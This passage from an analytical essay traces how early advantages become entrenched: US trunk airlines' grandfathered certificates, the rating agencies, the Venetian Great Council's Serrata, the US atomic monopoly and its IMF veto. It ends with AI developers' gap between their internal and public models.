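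Seven of the ten trunk airlines have since disappeared. Braniff collapsed in 1982 and Eastern in 1991, and competitors absorbed the other five. The remaining three, American, Delta and United, all received grandfathered certificates in 1939 and are the three largest US airlines in 2026. They have outlasted their protection, but all three have been through bankruptcy, and their shareholders' investments fared worse than the companies did.

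### The credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies rate bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized" agency. The SEC's staff recognised the three leading agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. To join them, a newcomer had to show that investors across the country already relied on its ratings, but investors had little reason to rely on ratings that did not count under the rule.

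Congress replaced this process with a formal registration system in 2006, and in 2010 it told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules. Several more agencies have registered, but the original three still account for more than nine-tenths of outstanding ratings. Many investment funds have written the three agencies' grades into their rules about which bonds they can buy. An airline passenger can try a cheaper carrier on the next trip, but a company that sells bonds with an unfamiliar agency's rating may find that some of the largest buyers can't accept it.

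## Venice's merchants and the closing of the Great Council

The airlines lost their protection because Congress, which had granted it, could also take it away. The merchants who ruled Venice did not depend on anyone else for theirs. They sat in the Great Council, the city's sovereign assembly, and between 1297 and 1323 they changed its rules so that seats passed from father to son. The hereditary nobility they created governed Venice until 1797, long after the city's great age of trade.

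A group that decides who may join it can keep choosing its successors after losing the advantage that brought it to power. The founders of an AI company are in a similar position if they control who sits on its board.

Venice's lead was commercial. In 1082 the Byzantine emperor, who badly needed Venice's navy, gave Venetian merchants duty-free access to 23 ports and their own quarter in Constantinople. In 1204 Venice helped conquer Constantinople and took colonies across the eastern Mediterranean. *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) argues that this trade first widened access to political power and then narrowed it.

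### The commenda contract

A merchant who left Venice for Constantinople in March could be back by July, and a successful voyage could more than double the money invested. But a voyage took more capital than most people had, and a lender could hardly seize the cargo once it had left port.

Merchants solved this problem with a contract called the commenda, known in Venice as the colleganza. An investor stayed at home and supplied the money, and a travelling merchant traded with it abroad. In the usual version, the investor received three-quarters of any profit and bore any loss, and the merchant received the remaining quarter of the profit.

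In August 1199, Giovanni Agadi entrusted 300 pounds of Venetian pennies to Zaccaria Stagnario on these terms. Suppose the voyage ended in one of three ways.

| Stagnario returns with | Agadi receives | Stagnario keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 600 pounds | 525 pounds | 75 pounds |
| 300 pounds | 300 pounds | nothing |
| 200 pounds | 200 pounds | nothing |

If Stagnario doubled the money, he could add his 75 pounds to another investor's 300 for the next voyage. If he doubled the money again, he would have 225 pounds of his own, and after a third success he would have 525. He could then stay home and finance someone else.

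The real Stagnario rose in roughly this way. His grandfather had been a slave, freed when his owner died. By 1207 Stagnario was advising Venice's governor in Constantinople and investing in other men's voyages. Few merchants can have been so lucky, since shipwreck, piracy and illness were common, but the contract let people with no capital try.

### Seats won and lost before 1297

Leading merchants set up the Great Council in 1172, after a mob killed the doge, the city's elected ruler. In the late thirteenth century a few nominators, usually four, chose 100 ordinary members each year. Other men had seats because of the offices they held.

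Puga and Trefler collected 8,178 names from the surviving membership lists for 1261 to 1296. In the early 1260s, 162 families had seats, and 21 of them held half the seats. By the mid-1290s, 47 of the 162 had no seats left, while 50 new families held 13% of the seats. Most of the new families were in long-distance trade. The Falier family, which had already produced two doges, fell from sixth place to 17th.

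These figures may exaggerate how fast the old families were declining. Puga and Trefler rank families by their seats in the 1260s, so some of those at the top probably held unusually many seats in that decade and would have fallen back anyway. A small family that held one seat every other year could also drop out of the lists by chance. These effects are less likely to explain the rise of new families, because only three of the 50 appear among those known to have been prominent before 1204. Even an established family could not be sure that its sons would sit in the Council.

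### How the Council closed

Historians call the closing of the Council the Serrata. *Venice and the Veneto during the Renaissance* (Knapton, Law and Smith, 2014) includes English translations of the laws. In October 1286 the heads of the Forty, a smaller council that older families controlled, proposed requiring special approval for anyone joining any of the city's councils unless he or a forefather in the male line had already belonged to one. Doge Giovanni Dandolo moved to keep the existing system and won by 82 votes to 48, with ten abstentions. Other proposals to change the elections failed later that month and in 1296.

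The rule that passed on 28 February 1297 was milder. Anyone who had sat in the Great Council during the previous four years could return if 12 of the Forty voted for him. A newcomer also needed 12 votes from the Forty, but three nominators had to propose him first, and they acted only on instructions from the doge and his advisers. The Council extended the rule indefinitely in 1298. Repeal required the consent of five of the doge's six councillors, 25 of the Forty and two-thirds of the Great Council, so two councillors or 16 members of the Forty could block it.

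Over the next 26 years the Council made it steadily harder for newcomers to get in.

| Year | What a newcomer needed |
|---|---|
| 1297 | Nomination, then 12 votes in the Forty |
| 1300 | Prior approval by a majority of the Forty, with at least 20 present |
| 1307 | Prior approval by five ducal councillors and 25 of the Forty |
| 1310 | Five councillors, 30 of the Forty and a majority of the Great Council |
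| 1315 | Five councillors, 30 of the Forty and two-thirds of the Great Council |
| 1323 | Proof that his father or grandfather had been a member |

The Forty also kept a register of eligible men, and from 1317 anyone who signed it without being entitled to faced a fine of 300 lire, worth more than 90 gold ducats. In 1319 the Council abolished the nominators. Eligible men would now take their seats at 25, or earlier if they drew a golden ball in a lottery. The law passed by 506 votes to 83, with 60 members undecided. Members had good reason to support it, because they gave up the chance of winning more seats at the next election but no longer risked losing the ones they had.

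### Why a closing Council grew

The Great Council more than doubled in size while it was closing, from an average of 415 members before 1297 to about 950 by 1323. Puga and Trefler estimate the second figure from two elections in which about 665 members voted, assuming that 30% stayed away. Of the 257 families in the Council in 1323, 107 had not held seats just before the closure, and 76 of those do not appear in any surviving list from 1261 onwards. Nearly all of these additions came before 1310.

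Puga and Trefler use a mathematical model to explain why a group that wanted less competition would admit so many people. Suppose Venice has 100 households, of which 12 sit in the Council, 28 are moderately wealthy and 60 are poor. The Council controls the state's weapons, so each Council household counts as three in a fight.

Making seats hereditary mainly hurts the 28 households that might soon have won one. The Council can defeat them by 36 to 28, because each of its 12 households counts as three. Reserving overseas trade for Council members would also hurt the poor, who could no longer get rich as Stagnario had, and the Council would lose by 36 to 88. But if it first admits 14 of the moderately wealthy households, it has 26 households and wins by 78 to 74.

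The model explains why the political closure came before the commercial one and why the Council grew in between. But Puga and Trefler designed the model with this sequence in mind, so its fit with the sequence isn't independent evidence for the theory.

### Two conspiracies and the Council of Ten

The closure met violent opposition. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono forced his way into the Council chamber with 11 companions, while armed supporters waited outside in St Mark's Square. Someone had overheard the plan, and the authorities executed all 12 that night.

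The nobles Baiamonte Tiepolo, Marco Querini and Badoero Badoer led a larger revolt on 15 June 1310, which came closer to success. A defector revealed the plot the night before, and a storm then kept their forces from coordinating the attack. Querini died in the attempt.

On 10 July a new body, the Council of Ten, met to track down the rebels' supporters. It soon took on other powers, and in 1319 it set up its own police force. Puga and Trefler report that as few as 20 families controlled the Council of Ten in the fourteenth century. In 1355 it quickly suppressed an attempt by a doge, another Falier, to overthrow the Great Council. The nobility needed informers and police to defend its rules. AI systems might do that work for a much smaller group.

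Historians disagree about what the rebels of 1310 wanted. Guido Ruggiero, a historian of crime in Venice on whom Puga and Trefler rely, thinks they were fighting the closure. Gerhard Rösch attributes the revolts to personal motives, while other historians attribute them to rivalry between clans. The University of Padua's *Lesson 20, held on December 01, 2022* (2022), a history lecture, notes that the conspirators came from inside the aristocracy and describes a negotiated outcome in which the government executed Badoer but let the other surviving leaders go into exile. The law passed two days after the revolt supports this account. It sent Tiepolo abroad for four years and let non-noble rebels ask the doge for mercy. A regime that believed the whole city was against it would probably have been harsher.

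### The galley trade

Galleys carried Venice's most valuable goods, including silk, spices and bullion. Private owners ran most of these galleys until the 1320s, when the state took over. It chose the routes and sailing dates and auctioned the use of each galley for a single voyage, and only nobles could bid. By the early 1340s the system covered the main routes from the Black Sea to Flanders.

A law of 1324 also forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their own assessed wealth. It would have stopped a poor man from carrying a rich man's money abroad, as Stagnario had done, although the office that enforced it operated only from time to time.

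Puga and Trefler looked for the effect of these changes in 381 commenda contracts. People from families outside the Great Council took part in 51% of the contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27% of those from 1310 to 1323, and one of the 34 that survive from 1324 to 1342.

The last comparison is less reliable than it looks, because all 34 later contracts come from one notary, a priest named Felice de Merlis. Commoners appeared in 16% of his contracts before 1324 (7 of 44) and 3% of the later ones. With so few contracts, chance alone would produce a drop that large about 6% of the time. The rule that only nobles could bid for galleys is better evidence that nobles kept the best trade for themselves. Commoners continued to trade bulk goods on less profitable routes.

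#### Who gained

Most nobles did not stay rich. Running a galley took a lot of money, and from the late fourteenth century fewer and fewer people controlled the trade. Wealthy families raised the money by marrying into one another. Between 1495 and 1529, 12 families held half of all the shares in galleys. In 1506 one merchant told his son, who was in charge of a galley, to agree with the other operators on a low price to pay for wool in Valencia. They then pushed up its price in Venice.

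Puga and Trefler measured how well connected each family was in a network of 6,959 noble marriages. Every family in the top tenth by connections in the fifteenth century had been in the top quarter by Council seats before 1297. None of the families admitted during the closure became important in the network. But the Tron and Venier families, which had also held many seats before the closure, were complaining by the sixteenth century that a few other families had captured the galley trade.

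Poorer nobles could still vote in the Great Council. In 1367 they passed a law requiring the Council to approve candidates for government jobs, which rich nobles had been handing out to their clients. The richest families opposed the law, and it passed only on the fifth vote. Between 1380 and 1420, further laws reserved particular jobs for poor nobles. A family that had joined the Council during the closure could therefore lose its fortune and still have a claim to government jobs.

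### A closure or an enlargement?

Other historians describe these years as a time when the council grew. Lane (1971) titled his article *The enlargement of the great council of Venice*. According to another University of Padua lecture, Venice needed to widen participation because of its war with Genoa, and the Venetians never concentrated power in a few hands in a crisis. The war may help explain why the 1297 rule passed after earlier proposals had failed. But it can't explain where the idea of hereditary seats came from, because the Forty had proposed something close to it in 1286, years before the war began.

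Historians agree more about how long the change took. COVE's *The Serrata of the Great Council*, a short summary that draws on Rösch, describes the closing as the result of decades in which the nobility expanded and became more clearly defined. Kohl (2014), in *The Serrata of the Greater Council of Venice, 1282-1323*, also treats it as a gradual reform that lasted more than a generation. The ruling class had to win support for the reform as well as enforce it, and Orlando (2021), in *Justifying the Serrata*, studies the arguments they used.

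The Council's growth is consistent with a settlement among rival families. If every established family is sure of its seats, none can use an election to shut out the others, and they have less to fight about. Puga and Trefler largely leave clan rivalry to other scholars, although it may have mattered as much as the threat from new merchants.

The two readings mostly describe different years. The Council took in many families between 1297 and 1310 and very few after that. The historian Stanley Chojnacki once argued that it stayed open for another seven or eight decades. Ruggiero objected that Chojnacki had hidden the sharp fall in admissions after 1310 by treating the whole period up to 1379 as one. Even in the early years, the Council tightened its control over who could have a seat while the number of seats grew.

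Later exceptions left that control intact. In 1381 the Council admitted families that had contributed heavily to a war against Genoa. They included the Garzoni, immigrants from Lucca who had made a fortune in grain. The Garzoni became the only family without seats before 1297 to play a large part in the galley trade. In the mid-seventeenth century, according to Venetian Studies' *The Venetian Patriciate*, other families bought their way in by helping to pay for a war over Crete. The nobles could raise money this way only because nobody could join without their consent.

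### What outlasted the trade

By the middle of the sixteenth century, industry had overtaken shipping as the main source of Venice's wealth. Puga and Trefler think the closure contributed by discouraging new merchants, though it is hard to separate its effect from other changes in Mediterranean trade over two centuries. The nobility still kept its political power for about another 250 years. Raines (2023), in *Il patriziato veneziano tra eredità repubblicana e modelli monarchici*, writes that the Great Council remained sovereign until 1797, when Napoleon's army ended the republic.

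Part of the reason is that no single noble could take the position for himself. The old popular assembly no longer mattered after 1297, and the Council kept reducing the doge's powers. In 1400 it forbade people to address him as "my lord". Janeković Römer describes how towns across the Adriatic, including Dubrovnik, closed their councils on the Venetian model. The method therefore did not depend on having Venice's trade.

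Wealth from trade gave the leading families influence, but they still needed 11 years to get from the first proposal to close the Council to the rule of 1297, and another 26 to make seats fully hereditary. They had to persuade a majority of the Council at each stage, and in 1286 a doge and 81 other members blocked them. A smaller group might have moved faster, but it would have excluded more of the wealthy and ambitious families, giving them a reason to revolt.

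## The United States after 1945: an atomic monopoly and a veto at the IMF

At the end of the Second World War the United States had two leads over every other country. It could gain little that lasted from either without the agreement of foreign governments, whereas Venice's merchants had only needed to win votes in their own Council. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 16 July 1945, when it tested the first one, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. It also had by far the largest economy, with close to half of the world's manufacturing output and most of its monetary gold.

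The economic lead that the United States held after 1945 gave it a veto over the most important decisions of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. It still had that veto in 2026. Its atomic monopoly, by contrast, brought no lasting control over who could build the bomb.

### A monopoly with very few bombs

American decisions about diplomacy, deployments and demobilization depended on how long the monopoly would last, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* points out. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years, partly because the United States and Britain were trying to buy up the world's best uranium ore before a rival could. But the Soviet Union found enough ore in Central Asia and eastern Europe. In July 1949, two months before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought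 mid-1953 was the most likely date.

The United States also had very few bombs. About a month after Hiroshima, the air force asked Groves for at least 123 and ideally 466. At the time there was enough material for one or two, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Nuclear Secrecy. The Past's *The ultimate arms race* puts the stockpile at nine bombs at the end of 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948. It reached 299 by the summer of 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

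Groves struggled to keep production going after the war, and for a while technical problems seemed likely to close at least part of the plutonium plant at Hanford. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes President Truman learning the true size of the stockpile in 1947, when planners thought they needed about 400 bombs. Someone who was there recalled that he "looked grim and gray". By contrast, an AI developer can copy a finished model in minutes, although it needs chips to run the copies.

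### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own all the material from which anyone could make a bomb. According to a history from Y-12, a uranium plant in Tennessee, the report argued that inspectors could not reliably police national programmes. It also argued, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that an agency which only enforced rules would know too little to recognise a threat, so the Authority had to do advanced research itself.

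Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but added penalties for violations, such as illegally owning a bomb. He also wanted a simple majority to decide on the penalties, so that no country could protect itself with its veto in the UN Security Council. The report had deliberately avoided discussing penalties and the veto, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history. The United States would destroy its own bombs, but only once the Authority could ensure that no other country could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

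Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those that existed, which in practice meant the American ones.

Each side asked the other to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb programme and open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had collapsed, the Americans would have kept their weapons and learned a good deal about Soviet industry. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs with no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly making some. Even if everyone had kept their promises, either plan would have left the Soviet Union without the Americans' knowledge of how to make a bomb.

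### Why the Soviet Union refused

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from the last three months of 1946. Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. He warned that in answer to one side's atomic bombs, "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else, may be found on the other side".

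The Soviet negotiators worried about how their refusal looked. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser, wrote in October that their position was weak because they seemed to oppose any verification. In November Molotov suggested calling for permanent international inspection, and Stalin agreed. But the inspectors would work within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

On 31 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted on a report containing Baruch's proposals. Ten of its 12 members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote suggests that the Soviet Union would have been outvoted under majority rule. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as dead by early 1947, although discussion continued into 1948.

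Better terms might not have secured Soviet agreement. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. Gromyko had a reason to present the failure as nobody's fault, including his own, but the timing of the Soviet programme supports his account.

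### Threats and preventive war

If the Soviet Union would not agree to stop, the United States could have tried to force it to. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with when foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had one in his pocket and conceded nothing. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent bombers of the type used at Hiroshima to Britain, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs. The Western allies kept the city supplied by flying in food and coal.

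Some Americans wanted to go further and attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The military case for this was poor. In late 1948 American planners had a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, but had only 50 bombs. In May 1949 a group of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that such an attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but concluded that it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun western Europe.

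Bombing would not have permanently stopped the Soviet bomb program either, because the surviving scientists could have started again. To prevent that, the United States would have needed to occupy the Soviet Union or inspect it indefinitely, and it had just sent most of its army home. An ultimatum would have had the same weakness, because nobody could have checked whether Stalin had complied.

Many officials also thought a surprise attack was wrong. NSC 68, a policy review prepared for Truman in April 1950, called preventive war repugnant as well as militarily doubtful, and that September Truman publicly called it a weapon of dictators. It is hard to know how much the moral objection would have counted if the military prospects had been better. A state whose AI lead kept growing might have to weigh the same objection against better prospects.

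### The treaty of 1968

The bomb eventually gave the United States a lasting legal privilege, but one it had to share with four other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that condition. Every other country that joins must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

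This is grandfathering, and the cut-off date serves the same purpose as 14 May 1938 did for the American airlines. China first tested a weapon in October 1964, a little over two years before the deadline, so it got the same status as the United States, which had tested 19 years earlier. Each of the five can also veto amendments to the treaty, so changing the definition requires all five to agree.

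The Soviet Union had turned down the Baruch Plan, but it helped to draft this treaty because it was now one of the five countries allowed to keep nuclear weapons. In return for joining, the other countries gained access to civilian nuclear technology, a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs.

The treaty binds only the states that join it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons (Israel does not confirm it). India first tested in 1974, seven years too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Even France and China did not join until 1992.

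The permanent seats on the UN Security Council were created before the first nuclear test, although the five states that hold them are also the five nuclear-weapon states. Governments agreed on the permanent members' veto at Yalta in February 1945 and signed the UN Charter on 26 June, twenty days before the test. Communist China tested its bomb while the rival government on Taiwan still held the Chinese seat, and took over that seat only in 1971.

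### Votes in exchange for money

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to found the IMF and the World Bank. Each IMF member would have a quota, the sum it paid in, which also determined how much it could borrow and how many votes it had. A member received 250 basic votes plus one more for every $100,000 of its quota (Leech 1998, *Power Relations in the International Monetary Fund*).

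The American quota of $2.75 billion brought 27,500 votes plus the basic 250, or 27,750. Panama's quota of $500,000 brought five votes plus 250, or 255. Panama paid in 1/5,500 as much as the United States but had about 1/109 as many votes. The basic votes were a concession to the idea that states are legally equal, but the founders did not provide for them to grow with quotas, so their share of all votes fell from about 12% in 1946 to 3% in 1996.

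The United States began with a third of the votes at the IMF, and its negotiators wanted to prevent major changes without American consent. They insisted that certain decisions require four-fifths of the total vote. The British, represented by the economist John Maynard Keynes, preferred a simple majority for everything.

### Keeping a veto with half the share

A member can block a decision by itself if the other members' votes fall short of the required majority. This takes more than 20% of the votes when the required majority is 80%, and more than 15% when it is 85%.

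| Year | US share of votes | Everyone else | Can the US block at 80%? | Can it block at 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 33.1% | 66.9% | Yes | Yes |
| 1976 | 20.7% | 79.3% | Barely | Yes |
| 1996 | 18% | 82% | No | Yes |
| 2026 | 16.49% | 83.51% | No | Yes |

The IMF raised the threshold in two steps. The first, an amendment that took effect in July 1969, required 85% of the votes for any quota change that came out of a general review, but left the requirement for other quota changes at 80%. (New Zealand printed the text in its *International Finance Agreements Amendment Act 1968* (1968).) The amendment also let the IMF create a new reserve asset, special drawing rights, and required 85% for decisions to issue it. The six countries of the European Economic Community, more than the United States, had pressed for the higher figure. Together they had about a sixth of the votes, enough to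 block a decision at 85% but not at 80%.

By the mid-1970s the United States also needed the higher threshold, because larger quotas for oil exporters were about to push its share of the votes just below 20%. Another amendment, in force from 1978, raised the requirement for amending the IMF's founding treaty from 80% to 85% and applied the same figure to many other decisions. Joseph Gold, the IMF's general counsel, noted in *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund* (1976) that the United States would be the only member able to block such decisions alone, although any group with more than 15% of the votes could also do so.

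The United States still had 20.7% of the votes when the members negotiated the change, so it could have blocked any amendment that did not protect it. Its veto now covers amendments to the voting rules, which gives it something like the control that Venice's nobles had over who could join the nobility.

Leech observes that the higher threshold let the United States reduce its contribution without losing its veto. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) also describes the falling US share as a choice that made room for new members and saved money.

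In August 2026 the United States had 17.42% of quotas and 16.49% of votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. Its share of votes is lower because members now divide about 5.5% of the votes equally, whatever their quotas. Japan and China have about 6.1% of the votes each, Germany 5.3%, and France and Britain 4% each.

### What a high threshold costs its holder

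Keynes warned in 1943 that the American rule, which set a voting threshold high enough for the United States to block a change on its own, would also let a small group of other countries block a change the United States wanted.

Suppose an organisation has four members, with 40, 20, 20 and 20 votes. Under a simple majority, the largest member can pass a motion with the help of any one other, while the three smaller members can pass one without it only if they all agree. Leech measures power by counting the combinations in which a member's votes turn a defeat into a victory. The largest member does this in six combinations and each of the others in two, so it has half of the power with 40% of the votes. If the threshold rises to 85%, no motion can pass unless all four vote for it, and the largest member's share of the power falls to a quarter, the same as everyone else's.

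Leech found something similar in the real IMF. He calculated that in 1946 the United States had 33% of the votes but at least 44% of the power over the governors' ordinary decisions, and that its power falls as the required majority rises. He concluded that Keynes was right and that the special majorities were short-sighted.

The calculation treats all combinations of countries as equally likely, which they are not. The IMF also rarely holds a formal vote, though Leech answers that members bargain towards a consensus knowing who would win a vote. A more serious objection is that his index gives no extra weight to blocking. The United States had already obtained most of what it wanted at Bretton Woods and could expect its voting share to shrink, so it had more to gain from preventing changes than from making them.

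The group veto that Keynes feared is possible in principle. The ten countries that belonged to the BRICS group in 2025, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and Iran, have about 16.9% of the votes between them. If they voted together, they could block any decision that the United States can, but India and China may not agree on what to block.

### The delayed reforms

In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to double their quotas and shift votes towards China and other fast-growing economies. The American share of votes would fall from 16.73% to 16.48%, still enough for a veto, and the country's total financial commitment would not rise. The reform required an amendment, which needed 85% of the votes, so it could not pass without the United States. Congress did not approve it until December 2015, after what the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* describes as a five-year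 struggle with the executive branch. By the middle of that month, 167 of the 188 members had consented to their quota increases. The reform took effect on 26 January 2016.

Congress held up the reform, an agreement among almost 190 countries, by not acting on it, and the other countries had no lawful way to go ahead without congressional approval. The administration had negotiated the reform and wanted it, so American diplomats were not using the veto to win something. A domestic institution whose approval is required can end up controlling a country's veto.

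In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in all members' quotas with 92.86% of the votes, a total they could not have reached without the United States. The increase takes effect only when countries with 85% of quotas have consented in writing. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) reports that 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented by late October 2025. The United States had not, and all the other members together hold only about 82.6%, so an increase once again could not take effect without US consent.

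The IMF has repeatedly extended the deadline, including in May 2026, when it moved the date to 15 November. In October the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States was still working to get Congress's approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

### Ways round the veto

China produced 3.6% of the world's output in 2000 and 17.7% in 2024, almost three times its share of IMF votes. In 2013, while Congress was holding up the earlier reform, China proposed a new development bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It opened in January 2016, days before the reform took effect. The Congressional Research Service says China's dissatisfaction with its voting share is widely considered one of the motives for creating the bank.

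China gave itself the same kind of veto in the new bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes and the most important decisions need 75%. The United States did not join, but Britain, Germany and France did, against its wishes. The American veto at the IMF could not stop other countries from founding a different institution. But the new bank finances roads and power stations, so it is much more an alternative to the World Bank than to the IMF. A government that can't pay for its imports still usually has to go to the IMF.

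While quotas are stuck, the IMF raises money despite the veto by borrowing directly from individual members, with Japan, China and Germany among the largest lenders. It said in 2025 that it had adequate resources. Lenders gain no votes from these loans, so the arrangement keeps the IMF working and leaves American influence unchanged.

The United States could still lose its veto. If the members reused the formula behind the 2010 reform, its voting share would fall by around 2.5 percentage points, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. That would leave it with 14%, too little to block decisions that require 85% of the vote. But it could refuse the change or ask for a different formula. Steil and Walker's *GDP-Based IMF Would Boost China’s Voice . . . and America’s* found that basing votes on economic output alone would raise the American share as well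 as China's. *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) suggested that other countries might offer an amendment preserving the veto whatever the American share, in return for American support for reform.

### Why other countries accepted the IMF

A country that joined the IMF could borrow dollars in a crisis instead of cutting imports or devaluing its currency. It had less say than the United States but was still better off than if it had stayed out. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up developing an atomic bomb, the one thing that would end its military inferiority, in return for a promise that the Americans would disarm later. Relative strength matters more to a country that expects to fight its rival than to a borrower, which can be content with a loan even if the lender gains more from the arrangement.

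The United States also needed the consent of different countries in each case. Its position at the IMF depended on countries that wanted to join. The Soviet Union sent delegates to Bretton Woods but never ratified the agreement, and the IMF opened without it. Atomic control would have been useless without the Soviet Union, which was the country most likely to build the next bomb and had the strongest reason to refuse.

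The IMF's other founders were not entirely free to refuse either. Britain was nearly bankrupt in 1945, and the United States made British membership part of the terms of a $3.75 billion loan. A country can use an economic lead to pressure others as well as to attract them, and the United States could far more easily threaten an ally with the loss of a loan than threaten Stalin with its few atomic bombs.

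#### Ikenberry and his critics

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry offered a general explanation in *After Victory* (2001), which compares the settlements after the major wars of the past two centuries. The winner of such a war has a great deal of power for a time, and weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. It can reassure them by setting up institutions that limit what it may do and give them a say in decisions. In return, they accept rules that favour the winner and will probably last after its power declines. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at this, because outsiders can see how they make decisions and have more reason to believe their promises.

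The IMF fits much of this account. American power was at its peak, the other members got a voice, and the rules have lasted for 80 years. The Baruch Plan also fits, as a failed attempt. The United States promised to restrain itself only after everyone else had given up the chance to build a bomb, and neither side trusted the other to keep its word.

The veto fits less well with the idea that the United States wanted to bind itself. A country with that aim would have accepted the simple majority Keynes proposed, under which the other members could have outvoted it. The United States instead set up rules for everyone and kept the power to block changes to them.

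Realist critics, among them Randall Schweller, doubt that institutions restrain powerful states at all. Their best example from the IMF is 15 August 1971, when the United States broke a central commitment of the Bretton Woods system by ceasing to exchange other governments' dollars for gold. Joseph Gold wrote that the country had decided to free itself from constraints that had become unacceptable. By 1976 no member was following the old exchange-rate rules. The United States helped to rewrite them, and the amendment that legalised the new practice also extended the 85% threshold, which made the US veto safer.

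The critics also argue that fear of the Soviet Union, rather than the institutions Ikenberry credits, held the American alliances together. The order's survival after the Soviet collapse in 1991 is evidence against this argument, but American power was then greater than it had been for decades, which could also explain it.

The United States has kept its veto at the IMF despite losing half of its original share of the votes. It hasn't yet had to keep the veto while another country's economy was clearly larger, which would be the hardest test. It still has the largest economy at market exchange rates, and its share of world output is larger than its share of the votes.

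## The private lead of AI developers and the positions they hold

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows exactly how good those companies' best AI models are, whereas other countries knew roughly how rich the United States was when they accepted the IMF's voting rules. The internal–external gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use.

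The two companies also have computing contracts, special voting rights and close relations with officials. Most large technology companies acquire these advantages, and having them is not evidence of a plan to seize power. Only some of them would keep their value if competitors caught up technically.

### How large the internal–external gap has been

How long developers keep a model private is easiest to estimate for older models. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research estimates that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. He estimates that OpenAI then kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months until September 2024. Shlegeris thinks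 competition has since pushed developers to release models sooner. His median guess is that working inside one of these companies is as informative as being able to see 2.5 months into the future. He counts only information useful for AI safety and excludes the benefit of using the newest models.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations. It had started using the model internally about a month before it published the test results, so outsiders learned quickly what Mythos could do, even though most could not use it.

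In September Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex, wrote that the GPT-6 Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that Sottiaux said Astra had raised productivity so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months, with products due in mid-2027 coming out at the company's autumn conference instead. Sottiaux was promoting a model that customers had just begun to buy, and he gave no measurements. Finishing a project six months early also doesn't mean being six months ahead of competitors, who may have sped up too.

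Astra's release did not close the gap for long, if at all. Three days after Sottiaux's remark, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents running a newer model, "significantly more capable" than Astra, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

#### What OpenAI's researchers do with their models

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on internal use. By mid-August, AI agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

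A competitor that wanted to give its researchers the same help would have to pay those prices, while OpenAI pays only what it costs to run the models. At $600 a day for 250 working days, that comes to $150,000 a year per researcher. The competitor would also get only the public models.

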